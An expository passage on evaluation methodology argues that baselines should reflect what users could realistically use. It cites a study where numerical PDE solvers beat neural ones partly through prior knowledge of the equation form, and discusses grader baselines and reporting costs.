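Some baselines are too strong because they have information that the system under test lacks. In *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers*, Chatain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2025) report that a standard numerical method had errors 10 to 100 times smaller than those of neural networks. The numerical method started with a general form of the equations and only had to learn the coefficients, while the networks had to learn everything from examples. Some of the test data also came from the same kind of numerical method, although Chatain and colleagues found similar accuracy on other researchers' data. The comparison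 is fair for someone who knows the general form of the equation, but it is weak evidence about problems where that form is unknown.

Majority voting over 32 answers is likewise the wrong baseline for a grader that has to check the only answer a user receives. A grader that only matches a baseline can also be worth using if the baseline costs much more to run. Siegert suggests comparing a forecast with whatever people would otherwise use, which works well in these cases because it excludes baselines that nobody could use in practice. If users have different alternatives, a developer can report a comparison for each one, along with each alternative's cost and the information it requires.
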